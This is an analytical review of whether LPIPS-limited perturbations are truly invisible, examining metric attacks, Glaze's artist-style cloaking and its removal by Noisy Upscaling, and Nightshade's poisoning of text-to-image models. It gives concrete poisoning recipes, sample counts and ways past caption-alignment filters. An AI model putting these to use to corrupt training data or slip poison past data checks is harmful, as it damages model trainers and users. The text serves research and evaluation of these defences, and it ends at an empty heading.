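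### High scores for changes nobody sees

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether a faint perturbation could make a metric disagree with people. They used the LPIPS dataset, in which each sample contains an original image patch and two distorted versions, and kept the 12,227 samples where all five judges had picked the same version as closer to the original. They then perturbed the version that the metric ranked as closer until it ranked the other one as closer. If the perturbation is too faint to see, people would presumably keep their original choice, making the metric's new ranking wrong.

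Write s for the metric's distance from the original to the version under attack, and t for its distance to the other version. The program perturbs the image to lower

t / (t + s).

This ratio starts above one half because s is smaller than t, and the ranking reverses when the ratio falls below one half. In the main attack, the program takes up to 30 small steps and changes no pixel value by more than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is less than 4 levels out of 255. A second attack changes a single pixel. The table's shares of reversed rankings cover only the sets where the metric agreed with people before the attack.

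| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by small steps | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean pixel distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

DISTS is a later learned metric that compares overall statistics of the features as well as their positions. LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people most often before the attack, but small steps reversed more than three-quarters of its correct rankings. In those sets, the two versions' scores had differed by an average of 0.169. The pairs with the closest scores probably reversed first, so the typical rise was smaller than that. Even so, changes of a few levels moved LPIPS enough to matter for a rule that separates "similar" from "noticeably different" by 0.1.

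Ghildyal and Liu inspected the images themselves and relied on the small pixel error, without running a new test with viewers. The error averaged 1.3 levels (root mean square) for the small-step attack on LPIPS with AlexNet. Laidlaw and colleagues' results offer some independent support. When pixel values could change by at most 4 levels, people called only 11% of pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

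The single-pixel attack is less clearly imperceptible. One example has a root mean square error of 1.38 levels. On a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, the altered pixel must have changed by about 88 levels (1.38 × 64), assuming its three colour values changed equally. A viewer might well spot that in a smooth area, although Ghildyal and Liu consider it suitably imperceptible.

*R-LPIPS* tests for the same weakness, starting from a clean photograph instead of a distorted one. It searches for the perturbation that maximizes LPIPS while changing no pixel by more than 0.05. The resulting images received high LPIPS scores even though their content had not changed. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is nearly 13 levels on the 0–255 scale, and many people notice smaller changes. Some of the high scores may therefore have been partly right.

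This kind of error makes the attack less effective, because a program with an LPIPS budget will reject some perturbations that nobody would have noticed. It does not help a poisoner pass off a visible change as hidden.

### Whether a second metric catches the error

A second metric reported beside LPIPS may fail on the same images. To test this, Ghildyal and Liu computed perturbations against LPIPS with AlexNet and scored the same images with other metrics. They first used an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. It reversed 4,658 of 11,303 correct rankings, and they kept the 2,726 image sets with the least visible changes.

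The shifted images caused few errors in most other metrics. They reversed 6% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 6% by DISTS and 4% by SSIM, but 31% by PIM-1, a metric trained on neighbouring video frames. When Ghildyal and Liu added 20 small steps of pixel noise, again computed against LPIPS with AlexNet, the shares rose to 43% for LPIPS with VGG, 33% for DISTS and 26% for SSIM. The share for Euclidean distance was lower, at 12%.

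Transfer was much weaker on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Perturbations computed in 20 small steps against the AlexNet version of LPIPS reversed 11.4% of the VGG version's correct rankings and 4.0% of DISTS's. A second metric is therefore a better check on larger images than the results on small patches suggest, as long as the attacker has not also optimised against it.

### Low scores for changes people do see

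A low score for a visible change is the more serious error for a claim of stealth. Ghildyal and Liu came closest to showing this error when they ran their attack in reverse. They took the version that people had unanimously judged further from the original and perturbed it so that LPIPS with AlexNet would rank it as closer. This worked in 6,758 of 11,303 sets (59.9%), with an average pixel error of 1.27 levels. The perturbation was far too small to repair the visible distortion, so the attack lowered the score without making the image look more like the original.

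The experiment shows that LPIPS can be wrong in this direction, but only relative to another image, so the score may still have been too high for a poisoner to accept the change as hidden. The program also only had to lower LPIPS, whereas a poisoner must make the attack work as well.

That second objective may make the error more likely. Suppose a poisoner sets an LPIPS budget of 0.05 and the program can choose among three perturbations:

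| Perturbation | LPIPS | Viewers who notice | Shift in the target model's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 5% | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 50% | 3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0% | 4 |

The program will choose B. It rejects C, the strongest and least visible, because LPIPS overstates the change. It chooses B over A because B moves the features further and the program has no information about viewers. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. More visible changes are often larger, and larger changes tend to have more effect, so when LPIPS gives a conspicuous change and a faint one the same score, the program is more likely to choose the conspicuous one.

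LPIPS leaves room for such changes because about half of the learned weights in its AlexNet version are zero, so a difference that appears only in the corresponding channels adds nothing to the score. The penalty's gradient is also zero in those channels, so an optimiser that follows it needs no separate information about the weights. Whether the optimiser can find a pixel change that mainly affects those channels and is also visible to people depends on the image.

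The claim that a poisoner who optimises against LPIPS will end up with visible changes is thus an inference. The gap between LPA and PPGD fits it, but could have another explanation. There is also some evidence against it, since six of the 21 groups in Laidlaw and colleagues' study came from attacks limited by LPIPS, and the overall correlation was still 0.94. A direct test would pair perturbations optimised under an LPIPS limit with others that have the same LPIPS score but came from a different process, and ask people which they notice more.

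### Spreading a perturbation more thinly

*How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) shows how easily a lower LPIPS score can be mistaken for a less visible change. The paper examines attacks with a limit on L1 distance, which restricts the total change but not how the attacker spreads it. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 20, an attacker could move 20 colour values across their whole range or make tiny changes to thousands. Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to each value. At a cap of 4/255, an attacker must change at least 1,275 values to use the full 20.

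In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary classifier, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate while reducing the largest change in an image by about 80%. The cap has to apply from the start of optimisation. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished perturbations to 16/255, the success rate of one attack on small photographs fell to 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when the cap applied throughout. Results were more mixed for classifiers trained to resist attacks, and against two of them, one attack kept its success only without the cap.

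LPIPS fell as well. The medians for three attacks on an ImageNet classifier were:

| Attack | Cap | Success, uncapped → capped | LPIPS, uncapped → capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.4% → 85.5% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 |
| FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 90.1% → 88.6% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 |

DISTS fell in all three cases too. Both metrics also fell when Shirian and colleagues compared only images on which the attack fooled the classifier under both conditions. They did not test viewers. They say the results are consistent with the changes being less conspicuous, but caution that the measurements do not directly establish that people are less likely to detect the perturbations.

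The uncapped images show why this caution is justified. In a comparison that matched the total change, the median uncapped APGD-L1 perturbation changed at least one colour value by 0.457, or about 117 levels out of 255. A speck that strong could be visible against a plain background. Yet the attack's median LPIPS was 0.0155, less than a tenth of the 0.2 that some authors use as the limit for similar images. LPIPS averages over positions, so a few strong specks may hardly change the score. The cap may well have made the images look cleaner, but their LPIPS would have been low with or without it.

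### Metrics designed to be harder to fool

DISTS resisted the small-step attack better than LPIPS in every test by Ghildyal and Liu, though the margin depended on the images. On one collection of 256-pixel images, the attack reversed 3.7% of the correct rankings by DISTS, compared with 73.3% for LPIPS with AlexNet. On another collection at the same size, it reversed 87.0% for DISTS and 100% for LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu suggest that the two distorted versions of each image were closer in quality in the second collection, which made their ranking easier to reverse. At 768 pixels, the attack reversed 32.5% of the rankings in the second collection for DISTS and 99.7% for LPIPS.

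A metric can resist perturbations aimed at LPIPS and still be easy to attack directly. Ghildyal and Liu had earlier built ST-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS that tolerates small shifts between images. The AlexNet version lost only 13% of its correct rankings to the combined pixel-shifting and noise attack they had computed against ordinary LPIPS. When they attacked it directly on the 768-pixel images, it lost 99.7%, the same as LPIPS. E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the images, lost 33% to the combined attack on small patches but only 1.4% to transferred noise on 256-pixel images.

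Another approach is adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed examples. *R-LPIPS* retrains LPIPS on the original human choices, with adversarial perturbations added to the images. Noise computed against ordinary LPIPS barely raised the R-LPIPS score. Noise computed against R-LPIPS itself raised it more, but the score stayed far below 0.5 and well below the values ordinary LPIPS gave.

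*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts instead from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It reports that metrics based on adversarially trained versions of CLIP are more robust than earlier ones, though it notes that adversarial training usually lowers a model's ordinary performance. It also notes that both LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer learned metric, are vulnerable to adversarial noise.

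In the tests in *R-LPIPS*, a metric does better if its score stays low when someone adds bounded noise. This is useful if the noise is invisible. But people noticed more than a third of perturbations at 8/255, and a metric trained to give low scores to noise of that strength could make a visible poison look better hidden. A metric used to judge a poisoner's claim should still give a high score when a program tries to lower it and the distortion remains visible. Ghildyal and Liu's reversed attack tests for this, but they report it only for LPIPS with AlexNet.

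## Glaze: how much visible change artists accept

In 2023, Shan and colleagues introduced Glaze, a free program for protecting artists' styles from imitation. They asked artists whether they would put up with a perturbation, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues asked viewers whether they noticed one. Shan and colleagues measured both the protection and artists' willingness to post the altered work at several LPIPS budgets, so their results can be used to compare how much a more visible change improves protection with how much it reduces that willingness.

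### How Glaze alters an artwork

To copy an artist's style, a person usually fine-tunes an existing text-to-image model, which means training it a little further on that artist's pictures. As few as 20 pictures and 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card can be enough. Each picture's caption includes the artist's name, so the model learns to connect the name with the style and can then draw other subjects in that style.

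Shan and colleagues first tried three existing programs that perturb photographs to defeat face recognition or unwanted editing. These programs shift an image's features indiscriminately. In an image generator, those features represent objects and their positions as well as style, so much of the permitted change does nothing to protect the style. Artists gave the best of the three a protection rating of only 41.0% under the same LPIPS limit as Glaze.

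Glaze concentrates the perturbation on style, in three steps:

1. **Choose a target style.** The program computes the average features of the artist's works and of each candidate style, such as "Impressionism painting by Monet". In the experiments there were 1,119 candidates. It ranks them by their distance from the artist's own style and picks one at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style too close to the artist's might make no visible difference to the imitations.
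2. **Make a style-transferred copy.** An image generator repaints the artwork in the target style but keeps its subject and layout.
3. **Move the artwork's features towards the copy's.** The program searches for a perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖², subject to LPIPS(x, x + δ) < p.

Here x is the original artwork, Ω(x, T) is the copy in target style T, and Φ is the feature extractor. The method resembles the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, with the repainted copy in place of the fish. Because the artwork and the copy show the same scene, their features differ mainly in style, and the perturbation mostly reduces that difference. The program enforces the limit through a penalty, so an image can end up slightly over it. The search takes 500 steps, or about 1.2 minutes on a fast graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. The artist then posts the perturbed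 original and never publishes the repainted copy.

Glaze doesn't have to move an image's features all the way to the target style. A classifier may still label a slightly shifted image correctly, but an image generator's output changes continuously with its features, so a partial shift produces a blend of two styles. Shan and colleagues argue that such a blend is often too incoherent to be useful to the person copying, for instance when Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes appear in a realist portrait.

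### What a larger budget adds

To test the budget, Shan and colleagues altered artworks at several values of p and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available image generator, on them. Artists compared four of the model's imitations with four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The artist-rated figure below is the share of raters who chose "successful" or "very successful". Genre shift, an automatic check, is the share of imitations for which CLIP's top three genre predictions did not include the artist's real genre.

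| Perceptual budget p | Artist-rated protection | Genre shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbation) | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% |

Raising the perturbation budget from 0 to 0.05 increases artist-rated protection by 88.7 percentage points. Doubling the budget to 0.1 adds 2.6 points, and doubling it again to 0.2 adds 0.2 points. That last gain is smaller than the margins of error Shan and colleagues report for the ratings at 0.1 and 0.2, which are 0.3 and 0.4 points.

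The diminishing returns likely have several causes. At p = 0.05 only 6.7% of raters remain unconvinced, so there is little left to gain. Once an imitation has clearly failed, pushing the features further towards Van Gogh no longer changes the rating. Because LPIPS squares feature differences, quadrupling the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 only doubles the differences it allows. The search also may not use all of the larger budget, since it always stops after 500 steps.

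The table has no value between 0 and 0.05, so it does not show where the curve begins to flatten. Most of the protection might already be there at 0.02 or 0.03.

The table also doesn't show how a larger budget would perform against someone who tries to remove the perturbation. Shan and colleagues chose p = 0.05 and used it in their tests of countermeasures. Nearly every imitation had already failed at that budget in ordinary conditions, so a stronger perturbation could hardly do better there, though it might have helped more against a determined copier.

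The harder tests at p = 0.05 lowered the artist-rated figure only slightly. It stayed above 90% when the artist and the copier used different feature extractors, and was 87.2% when the artist had altered only a quarter of the works in the copier's collection. An outlier detector given 20 genuine works by an artist detected fewer than 53% of the altered ones, and at least 35% of the images it flagged were unaltered. Researchers later built LightShed, a program designed to find such perturbations.

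### What artists said they would post

Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three randomly chosen pairs of original and altered works and asked, about each pair, whether they would post the altered version on their personal website instead of the original. At a budget of p = 0.03, 94.3% were willing or very willing. The share was just over 92% at p = 0.05 and about 33% at p = 0.2. Acceptance falls steeply over this range, while protection hardly rises.

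Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of the balance:

- at p = 0.05: 0.92 × 0.933 ≈ 0.86
- at p = 0.2: 0.328 × 0.961 ≈ 0.32

By this estimate, if every artist had to use the same budget, about 86 in 100 would post altered work and have it protected at 0.05, compared with 32 in 100 at 0.2. The larger budget would protect more artists only if the protection rate at 0.05 fell below about 34% while the rate at 0.2 stayed at 96%.

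The calculation generously assumes that artists would post what they say they would, that Glaze works equally well for those who accept the change and those who refuse it, and that nobody tries to remove the perturbation. It also treats the share of raters who called the protection successful as the share of artists protected. Artists who refuse the altered version count as unprotected, though in reality they may post nothing.

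Artists could also use different budgets. If the 33% who accept 0.2 use it and the 59% who accept 0.05 but not 0.2 use 0.05, the combined figure is 0.328 × 0.961 + 0.592 × 0.933 ≈ 0.87, about one point higher than if all of them used 0.05. A choice of budgets would therefore matter very little if the protection rates in the table held in practice.

The question was whether artists would post the images, so the answers don't show whether they noticed the change. An artist can see a difference and still accept it. Shan and colleagues describe the perturbation at 0.2 as clearly visible, yet a third of the artists would post the result. In written comments, artists explained that having their style stolen would be worse. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." More than 80% had already used watermarks or reduced resolution, both of which spoil a picture more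 obviously.

The same reasoning applies at p = 0.05. The share of artists who noticed a change could be anywhere from about 8%, if only those who refused to post the image saw one, to 100%, if everybody saw one and most did not mind. Shan and colleagues report that 92% of artists found the perturbations "small enough not to disrupt the value of their art", which is a fair, if slightly generous, reading of the answers. They also call the perturbation unnoticeable to the human eye in a figure caption, but the survey does not support that claim.

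The sample probably also leans towards acceptance. Shan and colleagues recruited through professional networks, with help from artists who were campaigning against AI imitation. Among the 1,207 respondents from whom the 1,156 came, 97% expected imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. People with that worry have more reason than most to tolerate visible changes to their work. The survey also leaves out the customers who look at portfolios, who don't have that reason to tolerate the changes.

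### Flat colours and smooth backgrounds

Wang and Bovik observed that noise looks severe on smooth areas and almost vanishes in texture, which suggests that Glaze's changes are most visible in the work of artists who use smooth areas. The team's own website, The Glaze Project, confirms that changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Emerson College's 2023 guide, *Protecting Artwork from AI Harvesting*, also lists simple shapes and straight lines of even width. Such pictures contain fewer visual elements for the program to work with, so it has difficulty disguising them without altering how they look.

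The Glaze Project's warning suggests that LPIPS does not fully capture the difference between smooth and textured art, unless the released program uses a larger budget for smooth art. A perturbation at the budget of 0.05 may therefore be easier to see on a cartoon than on an oil painting. Shan and colleagues give one acceptance figure per budget for all kinds of art together, so acceptance at this budget may be below 92% among cartoonists and above it among painters who work with heavy texture.

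Glaze has two main settings. According to Thacker (2023), who reported on an early version, Intensity controls the strength of the perturbation, and higher values give more protection but usually more visible changes. Render Quality controls how long the program searches for a perturbation. A longer search may find a stronger one within the same budget, so in principle it can improve protection without making the changes more visible. After altering an image, Glaze checks the result and warns the user if the protection looks too weak.

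Thacker reports that Glaze's developers consider styles with smoother surfaces, such as character design and animated art, more vulnerable to removal of the protection and say they require higher Intensity settings. Changes are also easiest to see in these styles, so an illustrator who works in flat colour has to accept a more visible change than an oil painter.

The team has tried to reduce this problem. Emerson College mentions a June 2023 update meant to work better on flat colours and gradients, and the Glaze Project says that version 2.0 works much better on such art. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* also lists better image quality among the changes.

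### Cleaning the images before training

The protection rates above describe an early version of Glaze against the copying methods that its makers tried in 2023. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1.1.1 against people willing to put in slightly more effort. The tests used the settings that maximised protection, so a low Intensity setting cannot explain the results.

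They imitated ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures from each. They tried four ways of weakening the protection:

- **Gaussian noising** adds a small amount of random noise to the pictures before training.
- **DiffPure** uses a second image generator to redraw each picture slightly, in the hope of leaving the perturbation out.
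- **Noisy Upscaling** adds random noise and then runs an upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and fills in detail.
- **IMPRESS++** is a more complex method that requires access to the inside of the model.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared each imitation with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five workers judged each pair for quality, and a separate question was which picture fitted the artist's style better. A score near 0% means the protection still spoiled the imitation, while 50% means viewers had no preference, so no protection remained.

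| Treatment of the Glaze-protected pictures | Preferred for quality | Preferred for style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Gaussian noising | 29.6% | 35.4% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Best of the four for each picture | 56.6% | 51.2% |

Noisy Upscaling was the most successful single method, leaving only a modest advantage for unprotected training pictures. The last row compares the best of four attempts on protected work with a single attempt on unprotected work. Scores above 50% there reflect a real advantage for the copier, who can try several methods and keep the best picture, but they do not mean that protected art makes better training material.

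Even the first row, where Hönig and colleagues didn't try to defeat the protection, is a poor result for Glaze. They got scores of 22% and 31%, but they calculate that the rates in the original paper imply at most 10% on the same scale. An imitation made from protected art should win only if it succeeded, which happened in about 6% of cases in the original paper, or if the imitation made from unprotected art failed, which happened in about 4%.

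They trace much of the difference to the fine-tuning program. They used a standard one from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The program Glaze's makers gave them imitated even unprotected art substantially worse, possibly because it used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1. If the budget experiment also used the Glaze makers' program, its 93.3% partly reflects that program's weakness. But artists in that experiment rarely judged the imitations of unprotected art to be failures, so the program used there cannot have been very weak.

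The two studies also asked different people different questions. Artists judged whether Glaze had succeeded. The later study's raters, who were not recruited for artistic expertise, said which of two pictures they preferred. An imitation could lose that comparison and still be good enough to take a customer from the artist. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses.

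Shan and colleagues had tested noise, compression and upscaling in 2023 and found that protection stayed above 85%. Hönig and colleagues may have got a different result because they ordered the steps differently. Shan's team trained the model on noisy or compressed pictures and then tried to clean up its imitations, but by then the model had learned to reproduce the noise. Hönig's team cleaned the pictures before training. They also replaced compression with random noise, because the upscaler was trained on noisy images and removes noise well but magnifies compression artefacts.

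With Noisy Upscaling, the quality score for Glaze-protected work varied between artists, from 12% for one contemporary artist to 56% for Edward Hopper and Alphonse Mucha. The low score is weak evidence that Glaze protected that artist, since imitations of their work were poor even without protection. Glaze gives artists no way to tell where in this range they fall.

An artist's fame made little difference to how well Noisy Upscaling worked. Across Glaze and two similar tools, it scored 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, by Glaze's makers Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), reported several limitations of an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, after running its code. One objection, as quoted by Hönig and colleagues, was that IMPRESS had little effect for artists the model did not already know.

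### More visible changes in version 2.0

Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had ended, so Hönig and colleagues tried it on one artist, Stas Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style. At the highest setting, it made more visible changes than version 1.1.1, spread evenly over the pictures. Noisy Upscaling still removed them and allowed almost perfect imitations, so the more visible changes gave this artist no extra protection against that method. This result comes from the researchers' own inspection of one artist's work, at a setting that favours protection over appearance, and it need not contradict the claim that version 2.0 improved image quality in general.

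According to the Glaze Project, the added noise forces the upscaler to replace many of the picture's pixels with its own guesses, which removes the perturbation but also some of the artist's detail. Textured art loses much of what makes its style recognisable, leaving the copier less to imitate, while smooth, flat art has little detail to lose. Flat-colour artists are therefore at a second disadvantage, since Glaze's changes are also more visible in their work.

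In the same reply, the team accepted much of the criticism. It confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but said that the method often degrades images badly, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast art. The team had first tested its own implementation of the attack, and after Hönig and colleagues shared their code, it added that the original produced better-quality images.

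The team also released version 2.1, with what it called short-term tweaks against Noisy Upscaling. It says this version protects better than earlier ones, though the effect varies a good deal between artists. It also says the attack works best on clear colours, smooth surfaces and styles the models already know well, such as anime. The team's evidence is a set of example images without viewer ratings, which is not enough to establish a protection rate for version 2.1 to replace the 93.3% from 2023, or how much visible change that protection now requires.

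### Whether weak protection is better than none

Hönig and colleagues argue that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have held back. Once a copier has downloaded a protected picture, the artist cannot strengthen the protection on that copy, and the copier can wait for a better removal method. The Glaze Project replies that virus scanners and spam filters are useful though imperfect, and that artists understand the risks and will update their tools and treat their pictures again.

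The comparison with virus scanners holds only for new work. An updated scanner can clean a computer that an older version failed to protect, but an updated Glaze cannot protect copies of a picture that other people already have. Shan and colleagues acknowledge in their original paper that a future countermeasure might leave previously protected art vulnerable.

Whether using Glaze leaves an artist worse off depends largely on what the artist would have done without it. In the 2023 survey, 53% of the artists who posted work online said they had reduced or removed it because of AI imitation, or expected to. If one of them keeps posting because of Glaze and the protection fails, their style is easier to copy than if they had cut back, though they still benefit from being seen. An artist who would have posted anyway loses only the processing time and any visual quality the perturbation takes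 from the picture.

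## Nightshade and poisoned captions: few samples under a fixed budget

Glaze hinders someone who fine-tunes a model on one artist's work. Nightshade, from the same team, attacks the underlying image generator, so the damage reaches everyone who uses it. This is harder because a company that scrapes the web may collect only a few poisoned images among millions of clean ones. In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues therefore tried to make each poisoned image as effective as possible while keeping the LPIPS budget at 0.07. Their results show how much a poisoner can gain without a larger budget, but not whether people can see the change.

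Nightshade targets one concept at a time, such as "dog" or "fantasy art", because a model trains on far fewer images of any one concept than the size of its dataset suggests. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns each appear with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. The poisoned images have to outweigh only the clean images of the chosen concept and closely related ones.

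### Giving a dog the features of a cat

Suppose the poisoner wants a model to draw a cat whenever someone asks for a dog. Nightshade builds the poison in three steps:

1. **Choose the captions.** From a collection of captioned dog pictures, the program ranks the captions by how close they are to the word "dog" in a model's text features. It keeps the top 5,000 and picks from them at random, so that a defender cannot easily reproduce the same selection.
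2. **Generate the anchors.** The program asks a clean image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times. These cat pictures, called anchors, supply the features to copy.
3. **Perturb the dog pictures.** For each caption, the program takes the dog picture that belongs to it and one anchor, and searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α × max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0).

Here x is the dog picture, a is the anchor, F is the image generator's feature extractor, p is the perceptual budget and α is the weight of the penalty. The search takes 500 steps, or about 94 seconds per image on one graphics card.

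The poisoned image should look like a dog, and its caption is true, but its features resemble a cat's. A model trained on enough of these pairs starts to associate the word "dog" with the features of cats.

The anchors matter because ordinary photographs of a concept vary widely, so the changes they make to a model's weights partly cancel out. Anchors generated from one short prompt are all typical cats, at least as the model represents them, so they move the weights in a consistent direction.

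### A soft limit at 0.07

The second term in the formula is the penalty, which applies only when LPIPS exceeds the budget of 0.07. At an LPIPS of 0.09, it adds α × 0.02 to the total that the program minimises.

The program can therefore exceed the budget if doing so lowers the feature term by more than the penalty it adds. Suppose that raising LPIPS from 0.07 to 0.09 lowers the feature term from 10 to 8. If α is 50, the penalty is 1 and the total falls from 10 to 9, so the program selects the image that exceeds the budget. If α is 500, the penalty is 10 and the total rises to 18, so the program stays at 0.07. The break-even value of α is 2 / 0.02 = 100. In general, the best solution stays within the budget only if α is at least the reduction in the feature term per unit of extra LPIPS, for every possible overshoot.

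Shan and colleagues give no value for α. They report the LPIPS budget of 0.07 but not the scores of the finished images, so readers cannot tell how many exceed the budget or by how much.

The formula adds no penalty for visibility until LPIPS exceeds the budget. If two perturbations match the cat's features equally well and have LPIPS scores of 0.03 and 0.07, they get the same total. If the second matches the features even slightly better, it gets the better total. Finished images will therefore tend to have LPIPS scores close to the budget, unless the search ends before reaching it. A penalty of α × LPIPS with no threshold would favour the fainter change unless the more visible one matched the features well enough to offset its larger penalty.

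Shan and colleagues say they follow earlier work in using 0.07, and they cite Glaze among other papers, though Glaze's main setting was 0.05. The 0.07 figure does not come from a test of what people can see. Glaze's survey of artists did not include work altered at 0.07, which allows feature differences about 18% larger than 0.05 does.

### How many images the poison needs

Shan and colleagues first tried dirty-label poison, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained one image generator from scratch on a million captioned images. They also continued training three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 new images (50,000 according to the paper's appendix). They measured success as the share of pictures generated for the poisoned concept that CLIP, used as a classifier, assigned to another concept. For clean models, this share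 is below 8%.

| Poison | Images per concept | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, model trained from scratch | 500 | 77% |
| Dirty-label, model trained from scratch | 1,000 | 92% |
| Dirty-label, existing models | 750 | 85% |
| Dirty-label, existing models | 1,000 | over 90% |
| Nightshade, all four models | 50 | 70–80% |
| Nightshade, all four models | 200 | over 84% |

Nightshade needs far fewer images, but it also uses better captions and anchors, so the table does not show how hiding the poison affects its strength. A fairer comparison would pair the cat anchors themselves with the selected dog captions, without the perturbation. Shan and colleagues describe this version as a stage in their design and reject it because the mismatch is easy to spot, but they report no success rate for it.

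Disguising the poison probably weakens it somewhat. A perturbed dog image can at best match the anchor's features exactly, as the anchor itself does, and with an LPIPS budget of 0.07 it will usually fall short. If the disguise does weaken the poison, Nightshade beats the simple attack because of its captions and anchors, despite the disguise.

A test with Glaze's method supports the same conclusion. Shan and colleagues needed 800 images when they used it to build poison for this task, about as many as with dirty-label poison. Glaze also limits its perturbation with LPIPS, so its large difference from Nightshade probably comes from the target of each perturbation rather than its visibility. However, Shan and colleagues do not give the budget for that test.

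The disguise also makes the poison depend on a particular feature extractor. Shan and colleagues computed poison with each of four models and tested it against all four, using 200 poisoned images per concept. Success averaged 91% when the poisoner and the trainer used the same model and 83% when they used different ones, with a low of 72%. Dirty-label poison does not have this dependence, because any competent model extracts cat features from an ordinary picture of a cat.

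### How far the small numbers carry over

For the model trained from scratch, the number of Nightshade images needed for 90% success stayed at about 2% of the number of clean images related to the concept, in tests with up to 100,000 related images. About 0.104% of the images in LAION-Aesthetic, or 624,000, relate to "dragon". If the 2% ratio holds at that scale, poisoning that one word in a model trained from scratch on the whole dataset would take about 12,500 images.

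The existing models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images, yet about 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt a concept, probably because the poison only had to compete with the clean images in the new batch. The low numbers therefore apply when the poisoned images end up in a fairly small update. A model would probably be harder to poison if the company training it mixed new images with a large share of its old data.

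The poison is difficult to avoid once a model has trained on it. With 100 poisoned images aimed at one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, the attack succeeded 85% of the time for that concept and 76% for its closest neighbours, so asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog" helps little. An attack on Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 poisoned images still succeeded 84% of the time after the model had trained on another 200,000 clean ones. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL's pictures got worse even for untargeted prompts.

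### What survives a caption check

Many trainers use a model such as CLIP to score how well each caption describes its image, then discard the pairs with low scores. When Shan and colleagues set this alignment filter so that it wrongly discarded 10% of clean pairs, it caught 89% of the dirty-label poison and 47% of the Nightshade poison.

| | Dirty-label | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the filter | 89% | 47% |
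| Survivors out of 300 | 33 | 159 |
| Images that must survive for about 85% success on existing models | 750 | 200 |
| Images to submit so that this many survive | about 6,800 | about 380 |

Thirty-three mismatched pairs are far too few to corrupt a concept, but 159 Nightshade images are more than enough. The filter lowered Nightshade's success by less than 4%. A dirty-label attack needs nearly four times as many images as Nightshade without a filter, and about eighteen times as many with one. Getting past the filter therefore makes Nightshade much more effective, even if the disguise weakens each image.

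But the filter checks whether the image matches the caption, not whether it has visible noise. It rejects a clean photograph of a cat if the caption mentions only a dog, but it can pass an obviously noisy photograph of a dog with the same caption if the noise does not disturb the features the filter uses. The gap between 89% and 47% is therefore not evidence that people cannot see a perturbation at an LPIPS of 0.07.

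The filter flagged 47% of the poisoned images and about 10% of clean ones, so the perturbation does have some effect on its features. Without that effect, it might flag even fewer than 10% of the poisoned images, because Nightshade selects captions that fit the concept closely. Shan and colleagues suggest that alignment models rely more on high-level content and image generators more on fine detail, so a perturbation aimed at a generator only partly carries over. With a larger budget, the perturbation might carry over more strongly. Each image would then be more potent, but the filter would discard more of them, though nobody has tested this with Nightshade.

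Filtering also deprives the trainer of many clean images. If 300 poisoned images are mixed with 100,000 clean ones, the filter discards about 10,000 clean images and 141 poisoned ones, so only 1.4% of the discarded images are poisoned. The paper reports this share as 63%, but at the same detection rates that requires a test set in which about a quarter of the images are poisoned.

Other checks did little better. A filter for pairs with unusually high training loss also caught 47% of the poison while wrongly removing the same share of clean images, and a filter for unusual training gradients caught less than 32%. Checking for a sudden rise in the number of captions that mention one concept also failed, because two clean samples of the same dataset often differ by more than the poison adds. LightShed instead looks for the perturbation itself.

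### No test of the budget or of visibility

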